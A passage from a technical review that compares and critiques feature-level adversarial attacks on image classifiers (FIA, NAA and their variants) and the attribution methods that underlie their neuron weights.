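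FDA would also choose the first change, since neuron A happens to be more active. But if the clean values are swapped to (1, 2) and the weights stay the same, FDA tries to raise A and lower B, so a move to (1.5, 1) counts as a success under its objective. That move raises the FIA loss from −0.4 to 0.6, which means that, if the weights are right, it makes the true class more likely.

FIA is also closer to an ordinary attack than it appears from its loss. The pixel gradient of the FIA loss adds up each neuron's weight times its pixel gradient across the layer. If the weights were raw gradients at the current image, this sum would equal the pixel gradient of the true class's score, by the chain rule. The first step of an attack with raw-gradient weights therefore just lowers the true class's score. FIA's first step differs only because it averages the gradients. Later steps also differ because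 the weights stay fixed while the image changes.

Unlike NRDM, FIA needs a class score to differentiate and a label to select that score, so its weights are specific to classification.

### The original results

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested FIA on the 1,000 images from the 2017 competition. These are their success rates, in percent, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
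|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 41.6 | 29.7 | 38.6 |
| NRDM | 90.2 | 60.3 | 31.8 | 38.5 |
| FDA | 81.3 | 42.4 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| FIA | 98.3 | 83.5 | 64.9 | 71.4 |

FIA beat NRDM and FDA for every pairing of surrogate and victim in this experiment. It was slightly less successful than MI-FGSM on the surrogate itself but far more successful on the other models, as expected of an attack that overfits less. Its advantage over MI-FGSM was smaller with VGG-16 as surrogate, partly because there was less room for improvement. MI-FGSM already fooled Inception-v4 81.1% of the time, and FIA raised that to 95.6%.

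FIA's margin over NRDM and FDA is weak evidence that it found the object's critical features, because the comparison ran neither older attack as designed. It applied FDA to a single layer instead of all of them. Ganeshan and colleagues had reported that FDA, computed on Inception-v3 itself, changed that model's label on 99.8% of images with a budget of only 4. In the FIA comparison, FDA's success rate was 81.3% with a budget of 16.

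For NRDM, the comparison used ten small steps. Naseer and colleagues had used up to 100 steps, each as large as the whole budget, and clipped the image back to the allowed range after each one. They found that NRDM kept improving with more steps, and that Inception and ResNet surrogates didn't produce enough distortion for it, which is why they used VGG-16. On VGG-16, both papers attacked the same layer with the same budget of 16. The middle column below gives the share of images that the victim got wrong, calculated from the accuracies that Naseer and his co-authors report, in percent:

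| Victim | NRDM, 10 steps | NRDM, up to 100 steps | FIA, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 73.6 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 72.8 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 57.1 | 86.4 | 92.3 |
| VGG-19 | 91.1 | 95.5 | 99.6 |

Comparing numbers across papers is risky, but MI-FGSM's results on these four victims differ by less than three points between the two papers. FIA's lead over NRDM shrinks from 8–35 points to 1–6 points. So on VGG-16, an attack without importance weights can come close to FIA if it has enough steps. FIA uses ten steps, after 30 gradient computations for the weights, and might improve with more steps. On Inception-v3, where Naseer and colleagues expected NRDM to struggle, the weights may matter more.

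### Testing the averaging on its own

A better test keeps the rest of the attack the same and changes only the objective. Wang, Guo and colleagues compared three objectives, each to be maximised:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \sum \big| f_k(x) - f_k(x^{adv}) \big|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \sum \Delta_{clean} \odot \big( f_k(x) - f_k(x^{adv}) \big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_3 = \sum \Delta \odot \big( f_k(x) - f_k(x^{adv}) \big)$$

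$\mathcal{L}_1$ is plain distance. $\mathcal{L}_2$ uses $\Delta_{clean}$, the raw gradient from the unmasked photograph, and $\mathcal{L}_3$ uses the aggregate gradient. Maximising $\mathcal{L}_3$ is the same as minimising the FIA loss, because the clean feature map is a constant. $\mathcal{L}_3$ outperformed the other two by a large margin in every case tested.

The difference between $\mathcal{L}_2$ and $\mathcal{L}_3$ is good evidence that averaging improves transfer, since both use signed weights and differ only in the averaging. But averaging may help for a reason other than better detection of objects. Gradients averaged over 30 damaged versions of the image may remain more accurate than a raw gradient as the attack moves away from the original. One could test this by masking only the background in one run and only the object in another, with the same number of missing pixels. If averaging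 helps by picking out features that stay stable when their surroundings change, masking the background should give better weights.

Wang, Guo and colleagues also varied the drop rate $p_d$ from 0.1 to 0.5 and the number of copies from 5 to 40, using Inception-v3 as surrogate. More copies helped, with diminishing returns. The best drop rate was between 0.2 and 0.3 for ordinary victims and around 0.1 for adversarially trained ones. At 0.5, success against ordinary victims fell sharply, which the team attributed to the loss of structural information. They adopted 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, so their reported results assume that the attacker knows which kind of victim to expect. The different optima also suggest that no single set of weights captures the important features of a photograph for all models.

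### Masking patches instead of pixels

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so when one goes missing, those around it still carry most of its information. Dropping single pixels also leaves specks that themselves disturb the feature map. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch*, argue that FIA's weights suffer from both problems. Their Random Patch Attack (RPA) has the same loss as FIA but changes how it masks the copies:

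- It divides the image into square patches and selects some of them at random, with a probability of 0.3 for ordinary victims.
- It multiplies the selected areas by random values between 0 and 1, so it usually dims them instead of blacking them out.
- It alternates between patches 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide.
- It averages over 60 copies instead of 30.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, RPA fooled Inception-v4 85.7% of the time and FIA 83.5%. The largest gain on an ordinary victim was with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and Inception-ResNet-v2 as the victim, where RPA succeeded 85.7% of the time and FIA 77.4%. On average, RPA improved on the best previous attack by 2.9 percentage points against ordinary convolutional victims, 4.7 against adversarially trained ones and 4.6 against vision transformers.

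These comparisons change the patch size, the dimming and the number of copies at once. But Zhang and his co-authors also compared sets of patch sizes, and the full set of four gave the highest success. Success levelled off, and sometimes fell, as the number of copies grew, so the extra copies probably explain little of the gain. Larger patches therefore seem to help, although a patch 7 pixels wide is still much smaller than most depicted objects.

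*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) starts from a similar observation, that the regions a network relies on tend to be clustered, but smooths the aggregate gradient itself with a Gaussian blur. It applies the idea to targeted attacks, which aim to make the victim model give one particular wrong label. The attack computes one set of weights for the true class and another for the target class, then uses both to push the image away from the true class and towards the target class.

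### Updating the weights during the attack

FIA computes its weights once, from the clean photograph. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, point out that the features change as the attack proceeds, so the weights may stop describing them. Their attack, FMAA, computes a new set of masked gradients at every step and adds it to a running total:

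$$\beta_{t+1} = \lambda \cdot \beta_t + \frac{\bar{\Delta}_t}{\|\bar{\Delta}_t\|_1}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}_t$ is the average gradient over 30 masked copies of the current altered image, and the running total $\beta_{t+1}$ replaces $\Delta$ in the FIA loss. The update applies the momentum rule of MI-FGSM to neuron weights. FMAA also uses ordinary momentum for the pixels. The published formula takes gradients of the training loss, but with those weights, lowering the weighted sum would tend to make the classifier more accurate. The weights presumably come from gradients of the true class's score instead, as in FIA.

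FMAA updates its weights, but older gradients count more than recent ones. He and colleagues multiply the running total by $\lambda = 1.1$ before adding each new gradient. By the tenth step, the gradient from the clean photograph counts about 2.4 times as much as the newest one.

With Inception-v3 as surrogate, FMAA fooled Inception-v4 90.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for FIA as run by He and his co-authors. Averaged over all victims, including the surrogate, its lead over FIA was 9.1 percentage points with Inception-v3 but only 1.7 with VGG-16. Besides updating the weights, FMAA uses 300 masked copies over ten steps, ten times as many as FIA. It drops 40% of pixels at the first step and 10% afterwards, and on Inception-v3 it attacks a different layer from the one in the original FIA experiments.

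The tests of $\lambda$ separate these effects better. He and colleagues varied it from 0 to 4 on Inception-v3, and success on four victim models rose, peaked between 1.0 and 1.5, and then fell. The weights come entirely from the current image at 0, while at 4 about three quarters of the total at the last step comes from the clean photograph, which is close to FIA's fixed weights. Mixing gradients from the whole path worked better than either extreme. If outdated weights were FIA's only problem, the current image alone should have worked best. The benefit seems to come at least partly from averaging over more versions of the image, which is also how masking may help.

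## Weighting neurons by their share of the output

FIA weights each neuron by a gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change to that neuron. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* that a gradient can be close to zero for a feature the model relies on heavily. Their attack, NAA, instead starts from the share of the class score that passes through each neuron.

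### Gradient saturation

A gradient is a poor measure of a feature's importance because the score can saturate, meaning that it stops rising as the feature gets stronger. Suppose that a class score is $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, where $x$ is the strength of the feature. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, yet removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this function to illustrate the problem in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.

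In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), the same three researchers had already measured this effect in a real network. They dimmed 30 ImageNet photographs evenly, from full brightness to black, and recorded how GoogLeNet's probability for its top class changed. The curve flattened for every photograph, and for most it was already flat at 20% of full brightness. The class scores from which the probabilities are computed flattened too.

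FIA averages its gradient over 30 masked copies of the input. Zhang, Wu and colleagues say so when they describe their baselines, though they also object that FIA takes its gradient at the original input. But masking may not help much. With 30% of its pixels black, a copy keeps about 70% of the photograph's brightness, which is well inside the flat region for most of the 30 photographs. The comparison is rough, since black specks probably disturb a network more than uniform dimming does. In a closer test, Sundararajan and colleagues used a photograph of a camera in which most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it, and blacked out those areas. The probability of "reflex camera" went from 0.994 to 0.997, so the areas were irrelevant, but most of the high gradients still fell outside the camera.

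Even so, saturation may harm FIA less than these pixel measurements suggest. Activations in GoogLeNet's middle layers also levelled off as the image brightened, so some of the flattening happens in the lower layers, whereas FIA uses only the gradient through the layers above the one it attacks. If those gradients all shrank by the same factor, that wouldn't matter either, because the weights' relative sizes would stay the same. The objection holds only if important neurons saturate more than unimportant ones in the upper layers, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues don't measure.

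### Integrated gradients and the share of a neuron

Integrated gradients avoid the flat region by starting from a reference image $x'$, usually black, and averaging the gradient over the whole way from there to the photograph $x$. Let $F$ be the model's output for the class, and let $g_i(\alpha)$ be its gradient with respect to pixel $i$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, from 0 (black) to 1 (the photograph). The attribution of pixel $i$ is

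$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$ For $\min(x, 1)$ at $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the change of 2 gives the feature an attribution of 1.

Attributions computed in this way have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i IG_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Each small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times the change in brightness. Adding up these changes over all steps gives the total change in output, and adding up only one pixel's terms gives that pixel's attribution.

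Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to neurons. By the chain rule, a pixel's gradient is a sum with one term for each neuron in a middle layer. Keeping only the terms that pass through neuron $j$, with activation $y_j$, gives that neuron's share, which they call its conductance:

$$A_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

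The shares of all neurons in a layer again add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

NAA approximates these shares as follows:

1. Take 30 copies of the photograph at evenly spaced brightness levels, from nearly black to full.
2. For copy $m$, let $a_m$ be the gradient of the output with respect to neuron $j$, and let $b_m$ be the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the image brightens. The share is approximately the mean of the products $a_m b_m$.
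3. Replace the mean of the products with the product of the means. The mean of the $b_m$ is simply $\Delta y_j$, the neuron's activation for the photograph minus its activation for the black image.
4. Write $IA_j$ for the mean of the $a_m$, the average gradient along the path. The neuron's score is then

$$A_j \approx \Delta y_j \cdot IA_j$$

Zhang, Wu and colleagues introduced step 3 to save time. They reckoned that computing every $b_m$ from pixel gradients would take nearly a million gradient computations for each copy. But Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had already found a cheap route to the exact version. The sum over pixels is just the neuron's rate of change, so one can record its activation at each brightness level and subtract:

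$$A_j \approx \sum_{m} a_m \big(y_j(x_m) - y_j(x_{m-1})\big)$$

Here $x_m$ is copy $m$ and $x_0$ is the black image. The only error left comes from using a finite number of steps. This method takes one gradient computation per copy, the same as NAA, so the approximation isn't needed for speed.

### The zero-covariance premise

The mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the covariance of the two sequences. Step 3 is therefore correct only if the covariance is zero. Consider two neurons and a path of two steps:

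| | Gradient $a$ at each step | Rate of change $b$ at each step | Mean product (exact share) | Product of means (NAA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neuron Q | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

Neuron P becomes active only in the second step, when the output no longer depends on it. Its exact share is therefore zero, but NAA gives it 0.5. Neuron Q becomes active while the output still depends on it, and NAA gives it half of its exact share. An output of $\min(y_P + y_Q, 1)$ would produce these gradients.

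To justify the premise, Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that $a$ depends on the layers above the attacked one and $b$ on the layers below, and that these parts of a network are independent. They conclude that the two sequences are linearly independent and so have zero covariance. But linear independence doesn't imply zero covariance. Neuron P's sequences, (1, 0) and (0, 2), are linearly independent, and their covariance is −0.5.

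The sequences also come from the same images in the same order. If the upper layers saturate, as the objection to FIA requires, then $a$ shrinks as the image brightens. If activations in the middle layer level off, as they did in GoogLeNet, $b$ shrinks as well. For a neuron that supports the class, two sequences that shrink together have a positive covariance, so NAA's approximation will underestimate the neuron's share under saturation, the problem NAA was meant to solve.

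Zhang, Wu and colleagues also suggest that the premise helps transfer, because an attack that treated the lower and upper layers as related would overfit to the surrogate. That may be true, but it fits poorly with their main argument that NAA transfers well because its estimates are more accurate. Running the attack with the exact shares would help settle this, but they report results only for the approximation.

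### What NAA minimises

NAA lets the attacker treat positive and negative attributions differently. It minimises

$$WA = \sum_{A_j \ge 0} f_p(A_j) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} f_n(-A_j)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the negative attributions count, and $f_p$ and $f_n$ can stress large or small ones. A neuron's attribution is positive if its average gradient and its change in activation have the same sign. For example, a neuron with an average gradient of −0.4 and an activation 2 higher than for the black image has an attribution of −0.8, and the attack tries to push it further down, to −1.0 or below, by raising the activation.

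In the main experiments, $\gamma$ is 1 and both functions leave their input unchanged. The two sums then merge into one:

$$WA = \sum_j IA_j \cdot \big(y_j(x^{adv}) - y_j(x')\big)$$

The black image's activations are constants, so they don't affect the attack. Without them, the loss is FIA's with $IA$ in place of the aggregate gradient. NAA is therefore essentially FIA with gradients averaged over dimmed copies instead of masked ones, and it doesn't weight neurons by their shares, despite its derivation. Noise may be a further difference, since Zhang, Wu and colleagues say they implemented $IA$ following SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies with random noise added.

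This kind of loss needs a slope. $IA$ is the same quantity as "internal influence", an earlier measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticised for getting signs wrong. Their example is a network with a neuron that computes $y = -x$ and an output equal to $y$. At $x = 1$ the output is −1, so the neuron's share is −1, but its internal influence is +1. That is the wrong sign for what the neuron contributed, but the right one for an attacker who wants to lower the output, because a weight of +1 lowers $y$. A weight of −1 would raise both $y$ and the output.

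The ablations are also evidence against using the shares. Success rose as $\gamma$ increased to 1 and then fell, so treating the two groups differently didn't help. For $f_p$ and $f_n$, Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried linear functions, logarithms, square roots, squares and exponentials, and the linear pair did best. By the chain rule, each function multiplies a neuron's weight by the function's slope at that neuron's attribution. Squaring therefore concentrates the attack on neurons with large attributions, while with the linear pair the size of the attribution doesn't affect the weight. They interpret the linear pair's better results as evidence that all attributions are equally important, but these results also suggest that NAA's success doesn't depend on knowing the shares.

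### DANAA's curved path

*DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) keeps NAA's formula but replaces the straight path from a black image with one that starts at the clean photograph. Each step moves every pixel slightly according to the sign of its gradient, adds random noise and clips the result to the perturbation budget. DANAA averages the neuron gradients along this path and multiplies the average by the change in activation from the path's start to its end, again assuming zero covariance.

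Jin and colleagues argue that a straight path limits NAA, and that an adversarial path gives a richer set of points at which to measure importance. One plausible benefit is that gradients from perturbed photographs describe the images the attack will produce, whereas a nearly black photograph is far outside the perturbation budget. With an adversarial path, however, the shares divide up the change in output caused by a perturbation rather than the difference in output between a photograph and a black image.

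The path may also be less adversarial than its description suggests. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a hundred times the gradient step of 0.0025. Whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 1, noise of that size pushes most pixels past the budget in a single step, and clipping then leaves them at the limit. By the published formula, DANAA mostly averages gradients over noisy copies. Larger gradient steps of 0.025 and 0.25 gave lower success on nearly all models. The tests covered noise levels from 0.2 to 0.4 but not zero, so they can't show how much the gradient-guided path contributes by itself.

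### Success rates

The comparison between NAA and FIA is fairly clean, since both use 30 gradient computations for the weights, attack the same layers and optimise with MI-FGSM. The table gives success rates in percent, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The first two columns of figures come from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, and the other three from Jin and colleagues, who reran the older attacks.

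| Victim | FIA | NAA | FIA, rerun | NAA, rerun | DANAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 79.1 | 83.0 | 86.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.1 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 80.6 | 84.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 71.8 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 53.3 | 61.5 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 64.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, defended ensemble | 20.0 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |

NAA's lead over FIA is small on ordinary victims, averaging about 3.5 points in the original experiments and 3.2 in the rerun. Across all five adversarially trained victims in the two papers, it averages 12.0 points in the original experiments and 5.6 in the rerun. Part of the original lead may therefore come from a weak run of FIA. Wang, Guo and colleagues had reported 23.5% for FIA on the defended ensemble, close to the rerun's figure, although they used different photographs. Zhang, Wu and colleagues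 don't say whether they lowered FIA's drop rate for defended victims, as Wang, Guo and colleagues did. Leaving it at 0.3 might explain their lower figures for FIA.

Rerunning an attack can also give wrong results. With ResNet-152 as surrogate and Inception-v3 as victim, Zhang, Wu and colleagues report 83.9% for FDA, which splits neurons by their activation, while Jin and colleagues report 15.7%.

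Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested seven further defences, this time adding two image-transformation methods to every attack. NAA's success rate averaged 57.9% and FIA's 52.0%. NAA led by 10.4 points against a defence that randomly resizes and pads the image, but by less than 2 against two adversarially trained networks. On one of these networks, all five attacks scored between 41.5% and 46.8%, so many of the successes may be images the network would have misclassified anyway.

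In other ablations, middle layers transferred better than early or late ones, and success rose with the number of brightness levels. The experiments used 30 levels to limit computation. More levels may help because they give a better estimate of the path average, or for the simpler reason that averaging over more versions of an image helps, as it did for FIA.

### Completeness fixes the sum, not the division

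Zhang, Wu and colleagues say that the attributions can "accurately reflect the attribution of each neuron to the output" because they sum to the output. This property, called completeness, does not guarantee accuracy, since a method that gave the whole output to one randomly chosen neuron would also be complete. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) does point out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution, because each score becomes part of a known total.

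Reasonable methods can also disagree about how much each input contributes. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path between these points, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so integrated gradients attribute 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. The Shapley-Shubik method instead switches the inputs from their reference to their actual values one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever input is switched second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one over the other "somewhat subjective".

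Neurons P and Q raise the same difficulty. Their exact shares are 0 and 1, while NAA gives them 0.5 each, so both methods reach the correct total. The exact method gives Q all the credit because Q becomes active earlier as the image brightens. But the two neurons are interchangeable in $\min(y_P + y_Q, 1)$, and both end at 1. Switching them on one at a time and averaging over both orders would give 0.5 each, the same as NAA. NAA's division is therefore arguably fairer here, even though its scores are wrong as estimates of conductance.

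Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the total depends only on the endpoints of the path, while its division depends on the path itself. Choosing a path requires more assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight path is the only one that always treats symmetric inputs equally, but their proof concerns the inputs to the function being explained. When an image brightens evenly, its pixels follow a straight path, but the activations in a middle layer generally don't. Symmetric neurons, such as P and Q, can then get different shares. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that conductance is the uniquely best definition.

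The attributions also depend on the reference image. A pixel that is black in the photograph doesn't change when the image brightens from black, so it gets no attribution, even if the network's output depends on it. In a photograph of a black swan, brightening changes the water much more than the bird. Sarpong and Commey describe black references as often pathological because black pixels can themselves be features. A white reference would give another complete set of attributions, with a different total.

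Direct tests confirm that completeness doesn't guarantee accuracy. Shrikumar and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits and reset the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from those for a black image. They compared the actual change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 255.5 for the exact shares, which are complete, and 255.3 for the product of gradient and change in activation, which isn't. DeepLIFT, another complete method, had a mean error of 145.7. The researchers warn that the near tie may not hold in other settings, because the product is vulnerable to saturation.

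Dhamdhere and colleagues removed whole filters, one at a time, from a GoogLeNet network and compared the drop in the class score with four measures of importance. They also used each measure to select five filters for new classifiers, and averaged the accuracy over four tasks:

| Measure | Complete? | Correlation with effect of removal | Accuracy with five selected filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | Yes | 0.79 | 68.9% |
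| Gradient × activation | No | 0.92 | 56.9% |
| Internal influence | No | 0.49 | 48.5% |
| Activation | No | 0.07 | 46.5% |

They attribute the high correlation for gradient × activation partly to the test itself, since removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient. Conductance did best at selecting filters. Internal influence, which NAA uses as its weights, did much worse than conductance on both tests. These tests measure what a filter contributed, but an attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower its activation.

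## Additive importance scores and what they cannot express

FIA and NAA compute their weights differently, but both give each neuron a single number and use a loss that sums the weighted activations. One number per neuron can fully describe how the neurons affect the output only if their effects are additive. In a deep network they generally aren't, so the weights leave out information, some of which matters to an attacker.

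### Additive importance and interaction

We remove a feature by setting it to its value in a reference input, such as a black image. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in a set $S$ keep their actual values and all the others take their reference values. If $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $v(N)$ is the output for the photograph and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output for the reference.

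Additive importance gives each feature $i$ one score $\phi_i$ and treats the importance of a set as the sum of its members' scores. These sums describe the model correctly if, for every set $S$,

$$v(S) - v(\emptyset) = \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$$

Completeness requires this only when $S$ contains all the features. Requiring it for every set gives $2^d$ equations in only $d$ unknowns (1,024 equations for ten features), which may have no solution, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar point out in *Faith-Shap* (2022).

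The obstacle is interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For two features $i$ and $j$, when the features in a set $T$ are already present, it is

$$I_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

A positive value means that the two features' joint effect on the output is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that it is smaller. An additive score cannot be correct for every set of features if any interaction is nonzero. Under an additive score, switching on feature $i$ always changes the output by $\phi_i$, whatever else is present, so every interaction is zero.

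Tsai and his co-authors found a clear case of words interacting in a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "never" and "forgot" each counted against a positive classification, but their interaction counted strongly in favour of one.

In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) define interaction for larger sets. The features in a set interact if the model cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out at least one of them. By this definition, even the basic operation of a convolutional network creates interactions, because it adds up its inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. Suppose one input contributes 1 and another contributes −1. The output is 1 with the first input alone, 0 with the second alone and 0 with both, so the interaction is −1.

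### Additive models and Shapley values

An additive score is not the same thing as an additive model. An additive model has the form

$$F(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant and each $f_i$ depends on one feature only. For such a model, the scores $\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$, where $x'_i$ is the reference value, are correct for every set. But anyone can compute an additive score for any model, and scores that add up neatly to the output are no evidence that the model itself is additive.

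The best-known additive score is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big)$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching the features on one at a time. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $T$ come before $i$.

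Shapley values are usually justified as the only scores with four attractive properties. They are complete, they are equal for interchangeable features, they are zero for a feature that never affects the output, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. But this justification depends on the assumption that each feature should get a single number.

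### When both features are needed and when either is enough

Suppose two classifiers recognise dogs by their ears ($x_1$) and muzzle ($x_2$), each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The first requires both features and computes $x_1 x_2$. The second requires at least one and computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. A photograph shows both features, so the input is (1, 1), and the reference is (0, 0).

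If the output requires both features, the feature added second raises it from 0 to 1. If either feature is enough, the one added first does. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of ½ in both models. Integrated gradients give the same scores. Along the straight path from the reference, both features equal $\alpha$, so the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $\alpha$ in the first model and $1 - \alpha$ in the second, and both average to ½.

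| Model | Shapley values and integrated gradients | Loss from removing one feature | Loss from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: $x_1 x_2$ | (½, ½) | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Either suffices: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ | (½, ½) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Average of the two: $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | (½, ½) | ½ | 1 | 0 |

The average of the two models is additive, so the scores describe it exactly. For the other two, the loss the scores imply from removing one feature is off by half of the output, in opposite directions. If the surrogate needs both features and the victim needs only one, removing the ears will destroy the surrogate's output and leave the victim's intact, and the attacker could not predict this from the scores.

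The plain gradient at (1, 1) does distinguish the two models. It is (1, 1) when both features are needed and (0, 0) when either suffices, and each entry equals the loss from removing that feature alone. But adding the entries predicts losses of 2 and 0, respectively, from removing both features, while the actual loss is 1 in each case.

### Why no single ranking works

An attacker might not mind if the scores were wrong, as long as they ranked the features correctly. Consider a classifier with a third feature, such as a collar, that contributes independently:

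$$F = (x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1.4. Removing features has these effects:

| Features removed | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone | 1.4 | 0 |
| $x_3$ alone | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| $x_3$ and either of the others | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The best single feature for an attacker to remove is $x_3$, but the best pair to remove is $x_1$ and $x_2$. No ranking of single features can give both answers, because any ranking that puts $x_3$ first also has $x_3$ in its top two.

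Different scores fail in different places:

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Loss from removing the top feature | Loss from removing the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradient averaged over copies, each feature missing with probability 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values and integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.0 |

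The middle row imitates FIA's averaging at its usual drop rate. The gradient for $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is 1 when $x_2$ is missing and 0 when it is present, so its average equals the drop rate. Once the drop rate exceeds 0.4, $x_1$ and $x_2$ score higher than $x_3$. The Shapley value is the average over all drop rates from 0 to 1, so it is 0.5. The comparison is only an analogy, because FIA masks pixels but scores neurons, but FIA's drop rate may similarly affect which neurons count as important.

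### An impossibility theorem about behaviour near the input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that users of complete and linear attribution methods may do no better than random guessing when inferring how a model behaves near an input. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Both SHAP (a version of Shapley values) and integrated gradients are complete and linear.

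The problem arises even with one input. The models $x^2 - x$ and $x - x^2$ both output 0 at $x = 1$ and at the reference $x = 0$, so any complete method must attribute 0 to $x$ in each. Yet raising $x$ slightly from 1 raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second.

The theorem generalises this example. Take one feature and a small range around its actual value, and suppose that a user wants to decide between two possible behaviours of the model within that range, such as rising and falling. The user sees only the attributions. The theorem has two main conditions:

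- The reference must have some weight outside the small range. A black reference pixel meets this condition unless the actual pixel is black or nearly so.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that follow either behaviour inside the range and are made up of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly recognises the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then, for any decision rule based on the attributions,

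$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip reaches this limit, since it scores ½ on both. The proof shows that for any attribution and any local behaviour, the class contains a model with that attribution and that behaviour. A user who sees the attribution therefore can't rule out either behaviour.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish that attributions fail for most models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods they consider recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The theorem doesn't depend on interactions between inputs, since it holds even for models with one input. The failure comes from using the total change between two distant points to infer the slope at one of them. This wouldn't explain why Shapley values fail to separate the two dog classifiers.

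Their experiments give some evidence of what happens in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images, then changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attributions predicted which way the output would move and whether it was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were almost always close to random guessing. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

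Attacks that follow the signs of pixel gradients fool image classifiers easily, so the failure of plain gradients is surprising. But these attacks change every pixel at once, so gradients that are nearly useless for any one pixel can still support a strong attack if slightly more of their signs are right than wrong. If all 150,528 values in a photograph had equally large effects and an attacker got 55% of the signs right, the net effect would be 10% of the maximum, about 39 times what random signs typically achieve.

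An attacker needs to know how the model behaves near the photograph, and for small enough changes the gradient is provably reliable. The theorem doesn't directly cover NAA's weights, which are average gradients and not complete attributions. But the weights fail on the same example, because the average slope of $x^2 - x$ between 0 and 1 is also zero.

### Products of many features

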